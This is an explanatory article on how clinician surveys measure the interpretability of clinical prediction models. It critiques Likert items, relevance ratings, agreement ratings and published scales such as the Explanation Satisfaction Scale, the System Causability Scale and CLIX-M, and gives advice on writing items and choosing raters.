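# Measuring the interpretability of learned models with clinician surveys

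## What clinicians are asked to understand

A clinical prediction model estimates something about a patient, such as the chance of dying in hospital or of returning within a month. In a learned model, an algorithm derives the rule for making that estimate from past patients' records. Developers often describe such a model as interpretable, meaning a person can understand how it produces its outputs. To support this description, they show a group of clinicians the model, or some account of it, and ask how well the clinicians understand it. The answers, given on a short numbered scale, are called understandability ratings.

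The usual argument for having clinicians read models comes from a large research project on pneumonia in the mid-1990s. The project trained several models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks did best. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that their AUC on one dataset was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived; guessing gets 0.5.) A less accurate method in the same project produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

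In a conference abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, recounted how the team took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals admitted asthmatic patients at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The algorithm's data included the outcomes but not the reason for them, so a hospital that used the model for triage could have sent home the patients who most needed a bed.

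Anyone could have found the rule odd, as Caruana remarks, but it took doctors to explain it. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, though nobody could see it in them. The team knew several ways to correct a network's handling of asthma. They chose logistic regression instead because they had no way to find out what else in a network needed correcting, whereas in logistic regression a person can change the weight on asthma by hand.

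Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate readable model to 14,199 of the pneumonia patients. The asthma pattern reappeared, along with two that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, probably because those patients too got earlier and more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because normal readings had been recorded as zero, leaving no patients in that range. Whether the asthma term is a mistake depends on what the model is used for. In slides titled *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under usual care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment.

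The doctors in this example looked at a specific claim and explained where it came from. Nobody filled in a rating scale. The example is good evidence that reading a model can expose a dangerous fault, but much weaker evidence that a clinician who reports understanding a model would have found the fault.

### Four things a survey can show

The meaning of "Do you understand the model?" depends on what the survey shows clinicians. It may show the whole model, one component of it, a list of the features or concepts it uses, or an explanation of one patient's prediction.

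Showing clinicians the whole model only makes sense if the model is transparent, meaning that a person can read its structure directly. In *Interpretable Machine Learning Models for the Digital Clock Drawing Test*, Souillard-Mandar, Davis and colleagues (2016) built a point score to screen for memory impairment. The patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven and then copies one. Nine yes-or-no items add or subtract points, and a total below 10 predicts impairment. A patient who earns every positive item has 15 points, but if the minute hand points at the 10 instead of the 2, the total drops by 6 to 9, which predicts impairment. A clinician can check this on paper in under a minute. The score had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.93 for the best unrestricted model and 0.73 for the best existing clinical score. A survey can show clinicians a whole score like this one. In *Automatic Construction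 of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), 18 clinicians compared pairs of complete scoring systems for four tasks, including sepsis risk and death in intensive care, without knowing which method had produced which.

Larger transparent models come apart into components. Caruana's second pneumonia model was a generalized additive model with interactions, which for a yes-or-no outcome has the form

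$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and each $f_j$ is a curve showing how much one feature raises or lowers the risk. The $f_{ij}$ terms do the same for selected pairs of features, and a heat map can display them. The model makes a prediction by adding up one value from each curve. The age curve is at about −0.27 for patients under 50 and rises to +0.35 at 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and one point raises a 10% risk to about 23%. Because the curves are added together, an expert can redraw or delete the asthma curve without changing the others.

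A clinician's rating of one curve applies only to that curve. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) trained a model of this type to predict death in intensive care. Twelve doctors reviewed eight of its 68 risk functions, of which 34 were for single features and 34 for pairs. The researchers concluded that interpretability varied with the complexity of the function and should not be generalised to the whole model.

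A survey can also leave out the model's structure and list what the model relies on. The entries may be raw features, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, in order of influence, or they may be concepts. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first estimates a set of named concepts, then computes its answer from those estimates alone. Given a knee X-ray, it estimates findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, then uses them to grade the arthritis. A radiologist who disagrees about the spurs can correct that entry and see how the grade changes. But a clinician who recognises every concept on the list still doesn't know how the model weighs them.

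The last option is an explanation of a single prediction. Sometimes this can be read directly from the model. Caruana's team also built an additive model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms, far too many to read, so they showed only the six that added most to each patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the list included 19 inpatient stays in the previous year. These terms were part of the model's own sum, but six of them could not account for the whole prediction.

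For a neural network or a large collection of trees no such list exists, and developers turn to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. Three are common in clinical work:

- SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and divides the gap between that and this patient's prediction among the patient's features. Each feature's share is the average change it makes when it joins the others, over every order in which they could join. If the average risk of heart disease is 10% and this patient's is 30%, SHAP might assign 12 of the 20 points to blood pressure, 5 to cholesterol and 3 to age. Averaging the size of the shares over many patients gives a ranked list for the model as a whole.
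- LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, with the closest copies counting most. For a sepsis alert, the output might be that lactate pushed the alert up and normal blood pressure held it down.
- A saliency map colours an image by how strongly each pixel affects the output. On a chest X-ray that a model has labelled as pneumonia, the colour might gather over the lower left lung.

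Surveys often mix these objects. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internists looked at three patient cases, each with a SHAP summary of the whole model, a SHAP chart for the patient, a LIME explanation and a counterfactual statement, which gives the change in predicted risk if, say, the patient's cholesterol were lower. The summary of the whole model got the highest mean rating, 4.5 out of 5. That shouldn't count as a win over LIME, because the summary describes what the model does across a population and LIME describes one patient. (The counterfactual has a problem of its own: it concerns the model's output, and a busy reader could easily take it for advice about treatment.)

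Explanations can also be written in prose. For *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four hospital specialists judged pairs of written explanations of a model that follows patients over time, scoring them on reasoning in clinical concepts and on how far a clinician could act on them. Clinicians who rate such explanations are also rating their wording and layout, which can have a very large effect on the scores. In *CHiRPE* (2026), a study of a clinical language-processing system, five clinicians rated seven formats for SHAP explanations on a seven-point scale, according to how well each matched their own way of understanding symptoms. Word-level plots received a mean of 2.0, and a graph with a short narrative received 6.0. Five raters is very few, but the four-point gap is between ways of presenting SHAP results, so it can't be explained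 by one model being easier to understand than another. A high rating also doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computed.

### Where a survey sits among the ways to evaluate interpretability

Researchers had for years called models interpretable based on a notion that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described as "you'll know it when you see it". Doshi-Velez and Kim defined a system as interpretable if it can be explained to a person in terms that the person understands. They sorted evaluations into three grades by who takes part and what the participants have to do.

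The most demanding kind of evaluation is application-grounded, in which experts do the real task with the model's help. For a diagnostic model, that means doctors making diagnoses. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a later survey of the field, adds that the researcher should compare their performance with a reasonable baseline. An evaluation still counts as application-grounded if the experts do a shortened or partial version of the task. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but gives them a simpler task, so the participants can be laypeople. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a new case (forward simulation), or work out what would have to change for the output to change.

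Functionally-grounded evaluation scores a model on a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of features, without experiments with people. The clock-drawing score got its label this way. Souillard-Mandar and colleagues took guidelines from clinicians, capped the model at ten features and penalised features built from other features, but no clinician rated the result. More recently, *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) scored eight models on interpretability to clinicians from the models' documented design. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such stand-ins most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them, but researchers can easily skip that validation.

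A clinician survey doesn't fit neatly into any of these grades. Its participants are experts, as the first grade requires, but a clinician who reports understanding a chart has made no diagnosis and predicted no output. Choosing between two explanations is one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's own examples of a human-grounded test, so a paired comparison is human-grounded even though clinicians are unusually well-qualified participants. Hegselmann and colleagues called their study application-grounded with some justification, because their doctors had to decide whether each risk function should stay in the model, a job a hospital might really give them. A paper that collects only ratings can't claim the first grade just because its raters were doctors.

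### The Likert item

Most of these surveys use Likert items, which are statements or questions that respondents answer on a short ordered scale. A five-point item in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* reads "I would trust a clinical scoring system generated by AI." In the Hegselmann questionnaire, doctors rated how certain they were that they could correctly understand and interpret the risk function they were shown, on a seven-point scale from "Very Uncertain" to "Very Certain".

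Items like these are popular because they take almost no effort to write and only seconds to answer. They also work for any model. The same certainty question could be asked about a point score, a risk curve or a saliency map, and it needs no answer key. But it records only how well clinicians think they understand, without checking whether they do. The other half of the Hegselmann questionnaire took far more work. The team found no validated survey that suited their purpose, so a machine-learning researcher, a medical specialist and a doctor with expertise in teaching medicine wrote three to five true-or-false statements for each of the eight functions, then tried the questionnaire out in interviews with two doctors. None of those statements could be reused for another model.

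### What the law asks for

Understanding is also a legal matter in medicine, in both Europe and North America. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are those who use the system professionally, such as hospitals. The Act's stated reason, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72* page, goes further: deployers should be able to understand how the system works and what its strengths and limitations are.

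These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already covers. Medical devices are in the second group, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. They might still be removed from it, because the Commission has separately proposed changes to device law under which the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*.

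In the United States, decision-support software does not count as a medical device if it meets four criteria in the statute. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, recommends a plain-language description of how developers built and validated the algorithm and on what data, along with relevant information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected inputs. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion however good its explanation, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. Software that analyses medical images fails a different criterion, so adding a saliency map does not exempt it from device regulation.

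Article 13 does not set a test for whether hospital staff can interpret an output. The FDA comes closer, noting that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion.

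## Deciding what to ask

Developers who survey clinicians to confirm that a model is interpretable often end up asking about something else. Some surveys ask clinicians whether they feel that they understand. Others ask whether a feature matters for the disease, whether an explanation matches the clinician's own reasoning, whether it is useful, or whether the clinician would trust the model. Survey researchers call the quality a question is meant to measure a construct. These are five different constructs, and a paper that reports any of them simply as "interpretability" can mislead readers who don't look up the question.

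### Clinical relevance

*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) describes BC-LLM, a method for building concept bottleneck models. A language model proposes concepts as yes-or-no questions about a patient's notes, and a statistical procedure keeps or rejects each one according to how well it predicts outcomes in data withheld from the language model. Feng, Kothari and colleagues tested the method at a hospital that already had a model for predicting readmission of heart failure patients from laboratory values and other tabular data. That model had an AUC of 0.60. With four concepts from the discharge notes added, the AUC on 500 new patients was 0.64.

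Four clinicians then rated 23 features from BC-LLM, the old model and two rival ways of choosing concepts. The researchers shuffled the list and rewrote the laboratory values as questions so that nobody could tell which method a feature came from. For each feature, the clinicians answered "How clinically relevant is the candidate concept with determining a patient's readmission risk?" on a scale of 1 (low), 2 (medium) and 3 (high). BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and no other method's averaged more than 2.1. In the paper's introduction, the researchers describe these relevance ratings as a finding that clinicians considered BC-LLM "substantially more interpretable and actionable".

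The ratings are decent evidence that BC-LLM picks features that doctors consider relevant to readmission. The blinding was careful, and relevance matters because doctors are unlikely to use a model whose inputs seem irrelevant. But finding a feature relevant is different from understanding it. Any clinician understands a patient's weight but could reasonably give it a 1. A clinician could also give a 3 to "Does the patient have complex medical history?" with no idea how the language model decides which histories are complex.

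If a survey had asked the doctors in the pneumonia project how relevant asthma was to a patient's risk of dying, they would surely have given it the top score. Those scores would have raised the model's rating for its asthma rule, which was its most dangerous term.

In the BC-LLM survey, too, the clinicians rated bare questions, without the direction or size of each concept's effect. They rated the questions one at a time, so their answers don't cover how the model combines the concepts, and nobody asked them to predict its output for a patient. The ratings also leave out a large part of the revised model, which takes the old model's risk estimate as an input alongside the four concepts. Feng and colleagues describe the old model's top features as difficult to interpret, and anything opaque in the old model remains in the new one.

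The claim about actionability is based on comments the clinicians made after they knew which method had produced which concepts. They pointed out that some concepts suggested things the hospital could do, such as making sure follow-up appointments were scheduled. The comments are useful, but they were unblinded, and the survey had no question about actionability.

(The instructions also asked the clinicians to use the full range of scores. So a 2.5 means relevant compared with the rest of this list, and nobody should set it beside a 2.5 from another survey.)

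An older study has much the same gap between question and claim. Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping*, trained models to read hospital discharge summaries and decide whether the patient had each of ten conditions, such as advanced heart disease or alcohol abuse. They compared a convolutional neural network, which learns from the text directly, with models that rely on medical terms extracted by a program called cTAKES. For each condition they took the five most influential phrases from the network and the five most influential terms from a cTAKES model. Clinicians rated all 100 on this scale:

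- 0: unrelated to the condition
- 1: associated with it in clinical experience, but not directly related
- 2: has to do with it, but is not a definite sign of it
- 3: a direct indicator, or very relevant

Across 300 ratings, the network's phrases averaged 2.44 and the cTAKES terms 1.9. Gehrmann and colleagues concluded that the network was more interpretable because its phrases were more relevant.

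Describing every point on the scale is better than labelling the points "low, medium, high", because two clinicians who both choose 2 probably mean something similar. The choice of raters is more worrying, because all of them had helped to label the discharge summaries and so knew the definitions of the ten conditions far better than an ordinary reader would. The researchers did not tell the raters where each phrase came from, but the raters may have guessed, since "EtOH abuse with multiple" looks nothing like a dictionary term such as "Ethanol Measurement".

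A more serious problem with relevance ratings is that they can penalize an accurate explanation of a flawed model. The network's most influential phrases for alcohol abuse included "heavy alcohol abuse", but also "Consciousness Alert", which presumably comes from a standard line in the discharge summary. If the network relies on that phrase, an accurate explanation should include it. But clinicians will give the phrase a low relevance rating, so leaving it out would raise the average. A team that chooses its explanation method by relevance ratings will therefore tend to choose one that hides the model's faults.

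### Agreement with the clinician's own reasoning

Cheong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, set out to explain a neural network that sorts white blood cells by type. They measured features that haematologists look at, such as the cell's size and roundness and the number of lobes in its nucleus. They then trained a second model to reproduce the network's classifications from these measurements, and used SHAP to find which measurements influenced the second model's predictions.

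Nine haematologists and laboratory technologists looked at 18 images, each with a prediction and an explanation based on the SHAP results. They chose agree, somewhat agree, somewhat disagree or disagree to indicate whether the features and the explanation aligned with their own reasoning. They agreed at least somewhat in 96.9% of their answers, and fully in 78.4%.

Cheong and colleagues cite the 96.9% as support for the system's interpretability, but their abstract describes it as agreement with the predictions. The survey item can't separate interpretability from agreement. At least eight of the nine raters agreed on 17 of the 18 images. Only six agreed on the last, and the dispute was about the diagnosis, over whether the cell was a reactive lymphocyte or, as the study had labelled it, a large granular lymphocyte. The form had no way for raters to record that an explanation was reasonable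 even though the answer it explained was wrong.

The item measures plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a person, whether or not it reflects what the model computed. The network classified 99.84% of the cells in its main dataset correctly, so the raters probably saw textbook features next to correctly named cells nearly every time. A list of features copied from a haematology manual might have scored about as well. A laboratory would still want to know if its staff found the explanations bizarre. But an expert's agreement with an explanation doesn't show that the expert can predict what the network will do with an unusual cell.

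### The wordings side by side

Many teams take their items from existing instruments. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, and *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reproduces a recent version. In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019) adapted the System Causability Scale from a questionnaire about software. In *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) present a checklist specifically for clinical explanations. In the table, items in quotation marks are verbatim and the others are paraphrased.

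| Item | Scale | Construct | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Based on the explanations, I understand how the trained model works." | 5 points, strongly disagree to strongly agree | Felt understanding | *Explaining AI Without Code* |
| "I understood the explanations within the context of my work." | 1 to 5, strongly disagree to strongly agree | Felt understanding | Holzinger and colleagues |
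| "How clinically relevant is the candidate concept with determining a patient's readmission risk?" | 1 to 3, low to high | Clinical relevance | Feng and colleagues |
| How closely does this phrase relate to the condition? | 0 to 3, each point described | Clinical relevance | Gehrmann and colleagues |
| Do the features and explanation align with your own reasoning? | 4 options, agree to disagree | Agreement with own reasoning | Cheong and colleagues |
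| "The explanations of how the trained model works are useful for the intended goals." | 5 points, strongly disagree to strongly agree | Usefulness | *Explaining AI Without Code* |
| How actionable is the explanation? | 4 points, not actionable to highly actionable | Usefulness | Brankovic and colleagues |
| "I would trust a clinical scoring system generated by AI." | 5 points | Trust | *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* |

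The trust item is about AI-generated scores in general, so a clinician could answer it without seeing one. "I trust this model", an item from a symbolic regression competition, at least refers to a particular model. Even then, trust may not reflect understanding. A neurologist could work through the clock-drawing score on paper, understand it completely and still not trust it because more accurate models exist. Many people also trust a laboratory analyser without knowing how it works.

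### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman and colleagues defined explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. Their scale has eight statements, which cover understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness, how to use the system, usefulness for the person's goals, accuracy, and when to trust it. Only the first is directly about understanding. On a five-point version, a clinician could strongly disagree with that statement, strongly agree with the other seven, and score 36 out of 40.

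The first statement has also changed, from "I understand this explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works" in the 2018 draft to "From the explanation, I know how the [software, algorithm, tool] works" in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025). A clinician who understands every bar on a SHAP chart but still doesn't know how the tool works would agree with the first version and disagree with the second. The 2025 study also calls its set of seven statements an "explainability scale", so someone comparing papers by scale name would take it for a different instrument, even though the statements are nearly identical to the earlier ones.

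To support the scale, Hoffman and colleagues reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Alpha is the usual measure of internal consistency, a form of reliability. It shows how far people's answers to the different items rise and fall together. For a scale with $k$ items,

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to item $i$ across respondents and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of their total scores. If the answers to different items are unrelated, the variance of the totals is just the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the totals spread out more and alpha moves towards 1.

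Suppose three items each have a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at 0.5. Their total then has a variance of 3 + 6 × 0.5 = 6, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3/6) = 0.75. Ten items with the same variances and correlations would have an alpha of 0.91, even though the individual questions are no better. Alpha needs at least two items, so it can't be calculated for the single questions in the BC-LLM, phenotyping and blood-cell surveys. For those, a researcher can ask the same people the same question again later, or measure how much different raters agree.

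A high Cronbach's alpha shows only that the answers to a scale's items correlate, though researchers often present it as evidence that the scale works. If clinicians were asked whether a saliency map is pleasant to look at, whether its colours are well chosen and whether it looks professional, their answers would correlate strongly. Alpha would be the same if the researcher called the total "interpretability", even though all three questions are about appearance.

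A scale has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Showing this takes more than face validity, which means only that an item looks right. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of asking people how smart they are compared with the average person. The question is about intelligence, but the answers may be biased.

They offered two kinds of evidence for their own scale. First, 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers judged whether each draft item was essential to measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. The standard summary of such judgements is the content validity ratio,

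$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

where $N$ is the number of judges and $n_e$ the number who consider the item essential. It runs from −1 to +1 and is 0 when exactly half do. Hoffman and colleagues counted "useful" judgements along with "essential" ones, which makes a high ratio easier to get. The averages for different groups of judges still came to between 0.43 and 0.60, against a recommended minimum of 0.50. Most of the judges were computer scientists, engineers or research managers, and the paper lists no clinicians among them. Many found a ninth item, about irrelevant details, confusing, so the team dropped it.

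(The alpha of 0.86 appears in the same part of the paper, with no mention of a separate sample of users. It may describe how the judges graded the items, which would say little about how users rate explanations.)

Second, eight students and junior researchers rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors. The good ones got a mean total of 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. This difference was large but, with eight people, only marginally significant. So the scale can probably detect obviously poor explanations. It was later published in a journal, in *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), and other teams have reported its reliability. For instance, *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) gives an alpha of 0.746 and calls it adequate.

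A harder test is whether satisfaction ratings can distinguish a useful explanation from one that only looks like one. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran such a test with 189 members of the public, using their own short satisfaction items, similar to Hoffman's. Participants chose the best age for people in invented cases to claim US Social Security benefits. During practice, one group got no explanations, another got explanations that accurately reflected the underlying calculator, and a third got text that sounded explanatory but contained nothing new. Everyone then took a test without help.

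In a study on choosing a pension age, people who had seen informative explanations made significantly smaller errors than people who had seen empty ones. They also earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than people who got no explanations, though the difference in average error was not significant. Yet the two groups that got explanations rated them as equally satisfying. Choosing a pension age is very different from clinical work, and doctors may be harder to fool about medicine than the public is about Social Security. A team that plans to rely on satisfaction scores could easily check whether its doctors are fooled by including a few empty explanations in its own survey.

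### The System Causability Scale

Holzinger and colleagues wanted a quick way to measure causability, their term for how well an explanation gives its user a causal understanding. They wrote ten statements modelled on the System Usability Scale, a 1986 questionnaire about software. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50.

The original paper shows how to calculate the score using the ratings of a single doctor, who applied the scale to the Framingham tool for estimating the risk of heart disease. The ratings added up to 43, for a score of 0.86. The paper reports no reliability figures and no comparison of good and bad explanations. Other teams have used the scale with clinicians anyway. In one study, 11 pathologists filled it in for a prognostic tool for tongue cancer.

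Some of the statements concern understanding, but others cover whether the user could change the level of detail, whether the explanations arrived promptly, and whether the data included all the relevant causal factors. An explanation that the user couldn't understand would still earn a fair number of points if it were prompt and adjustable. Agreement also always counts in the system's favour. A person who ticks "agree" for every statement scores 0.8 on the System Causability Scale, but ends up in the middle on the software questionnaire because its statements alternate between praise and complaint.

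System Causability Scale scores are also easy to misread. Because the lowest rating is 1, the lowest possible score is 0.2, and a person who is neutral about everything scores 0.6. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as an average response. This looks like the software questionnaire's average of 68 out of 100, but that questionnaire rescales each answer to run from 0 to 4 before adding them up. Equally favourable answers on the System Causability Scale would give a score of about 0.74, so a score of 0.70 would be below average rather than above it.

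In the same study, participants who stepped in to correct the model gave lower ratings on several statements, including "I understood the explanations within the context of my work". Trying to correct a model may make people notice what they don't understand, or people who were already puzzled may have been more likely to step in. We can't tell which from the ratings alone.

Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, did some of the checking that the original lacked. They asked fifteen experts to judge an Italian translation. They removed the statement that most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly, because its content validity ratio was only 0.08, below the cut-off of 0.49. It's an odd question to ask doctors, because they have to guess at other people's understanding instead of reporting their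 own. The researchers also reworded three other statements, including the one about causal factors, and left testing reliability to later studies.

### Newer instruments

The *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) covers a person's whole experience with an explainable AI system, which suits an interactive product better than a single chart. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) covers individual input features, so it is directly relevant to the BC-LLM survey. It has an eight-item version for numerical features and a nine-item version for categorical ones. In both versions, the items fell into two groups, one about understanding the feature and how it is measured, and the other about whether the feature is a sensible input for the prediction.

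The two groups correlated at 0.53 for numerical features and 0.66 for categories. People tend to find features more sensible when they understand them, but the correlation is far too weak for one rating to replace the other. At 0.53, the two share only about 28% of their variance. A survey like the one for BC-LLM could use both parts of this scale and report them separately.

CLIX-M is the instrument closest to clinical practice. It is a 14-item checklist for people who develop or review explanations in clinical decision support, and clinicians rate three of the items on four-point scales:

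- Domain relevance, from very irrelevant to very relevant, is whether the explanation is pertinent to the clinical task.
- Coherence, from very incoherent to very coherent, is whether it fits background knowledge, expert beliefs and clinical consensus.
- Actionability, from not actionable to highly actionable, is whether it helps the clinician take a safe and informed action.

Brankovic and colleagues advise against adding the three scores together, except to get an overall impression of usability, because each captures a distinct concept. In their example, a long hospital stay is relevant because it is a sign that a patient may deteriorate, but a clinician can do nothing about it. A total would hide that difference, which a designer needs to know when deciding whether to show length of stay on the screen. They recommend using several experts and reporting how many chose each category.

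None of the three items measures whether the clinician understands the model. The coherence item is similar to the question in the blood-cell survey and has the same weakness, because an explanation that exposes a strange pattern in the model will score badly for the strangeness. The checklist has separate items for correctness and for the limits of the explanation method, but a team that collects only the clinicians' ratings would miss them. The actionability scale is also lopsided, with one unfavourable option and three that are favourable to some degree.

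Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional and plan a Delphi process, in which a panel of experts works towards consensus over several rounds. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* (Barki, Chouchen and colleagues, August 2026) reviews explainable AI for cancer diagnosis and concludes that CLIX-M still needs validation in clinical settings. The review found no validated instrument that covers both an explanation's technical fidelity and its clinical relevance.

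### Writing an item

Since no existing scale does the whole job, most teams will write at least some items of their own. Here is the kind of item they tend to start with, for a survey about a sepsis alert:

> The AI's explanations are clear, accurate and helpful for patient care. (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree)

Each item should name the object it asks about. "The AI's explanations" might mean the chart on the screen, every chart in the survey or the alert system as a whole. If the clinician is looking at a LIME chart for one patient, the item should refer to that chart and that patient. Hegselmann and colleagues did this in their certainty item, which asks about the risk function in front of the doctor.

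A survey question about an explanation should name a specific task, chosen according to what the hospital wants clinicians to do with the explanation. If clinicians are only asked whether a chart is clear, they will answer with different tasks in mind. A chart can clearly show which finding set off an alert and still be useless for judging whether the alert is wrong.

Each survey item should ask about one thing. The draft item combines clarity, helpfulness and accuracy, so a doctor who finds the chart clear but unhelpful has no good answer. A 3 from that doctor looks the same as a 3 from someone who is lukewarm about everything. Clarity and helpfulness need separate items. If accuracy means accuracy about the model, it should be dropped, because a clinician can't see from the chart what the model computed.

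With those changes, the item becomes:

> Using only this chart, how sure are you that you could tell a colleague which finding did most to raise the sepsis alert for this patient? (1 = not at all sure, 2 = slightly sure, 3 = moderately sure, 4 = very sure, 5 = completely sure)

Helpfulness gets a separate item, such as "Would anything on this chart change what you do next for this patient?", with the options yes, no and can't tell. The new main item is longer than the draft and will probably get lower scores. The main item is still a self-report, but it describes a specific task, so the researcher can then give clinicians that task and see who gets it right.

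**Cognitive interviews are a good way to pilot the questionnaire.** In each one, a person from the target group thinks aloud while answering, and the researcher listens for questions they read differently from how the writer meant them. Attanasio and Mortezapour recorded five such interviews and made minor changes as a result. Their participants were students, but a clinical survey should use clinicians from its target specialty. It helps to ask participants to restate the item in their own words and explain why they didn't choose the next answer up or down.

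A few such interviews might well have caught the problem in the blood-cell survey. A haematologist thinking aloud over the disputed image would have objected to the name given to the cell before reaching the explanation. The survey can fix this by first asking which type of cell it is and then, whatever the answer, asking whether the listed features are good reasons for the model's label.

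## Choosing raters, cases and order

Good items can still produce misleading ratings if the wrong people answer them, or if the cases or the order of presentation favour one model. A survey at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, shows how much these choices matter. The team planned most of them carefully and described them in enough detail for readers to see the mistakes.

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, studied models that predict whether a COVID-19 patient needs a hospital bed or can go home. Ten clinicians, five from emergency medicine and five from infectious diseases, each looked at ten real patients. For every patient they saw a table of symptoms, laboratory results and X-ray findings, followed by three explanations in random order:

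- A Bayesian network, which is a transparent model. Its diagram links the patient's features to the outcome and shows probabilities beside them.
- A SHAP chart for a second model, a large collection of decision trees.
- A small tree from AraucanaXAI, a method that members of the team had developed. It imitates the second model's predictions for patients similar to the one on the screen.

The clinicians rated each explanation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree) on two statements, "I find the explanation intuitively understandable" and "The explanation helps me take a proper decision about the case at hand." After each patient, they also said whether they agreed with the prediction and which explanation they found most suitable. SHAP got the highest ratings on both statements and the Bayesian network the lowest. The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half of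 the predictions were wrong.

### Who should rate

The raters should be the kind of clinicians who will use the model, including in their specialty. In the Pavia survey, infectious disease clinicians chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation for 72% of patients. Emergency clinicians chose it for only 44% and chose AraucanaXAI's trees for 36%. In an interview, one emergency doctor liked the trees because they resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency staff use. *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI* (Orłowska, 2024), a master's thesis on the same survey, reports that emergency clinicians found all three explanations about equally helpful, while infectious disease clinicians found some clearly more helpful than others.

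If the team had recruited only from infectious diseases, SHAP would have won easily. With only emergency clinicians, the paper would have reported something close to a tie. (Each specialty had five raters, so one person with strong tastes could move a group's percentage by up to 20 points.)

Developers are much easier to recruit than clinicians, which makes them tempting substitutes as raters. Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018), in *What is Interpretable?*, tested whether machine-learning experts could predict how doctors would react to evidence about a model. They trained a neural network on records from 30,389 heart failure patients to estimate the risk of dying within a year, and built a website that presented evidence about the network in various sequences. The evidence included the data, the training method, accuracy figures, and simple linear models and trees that approximated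 the network. Fourteen doctors rated their confidence in the network from 1 to 5, and 30 computer scientists with a background in machine learning predicted how an average doctor would rate it.

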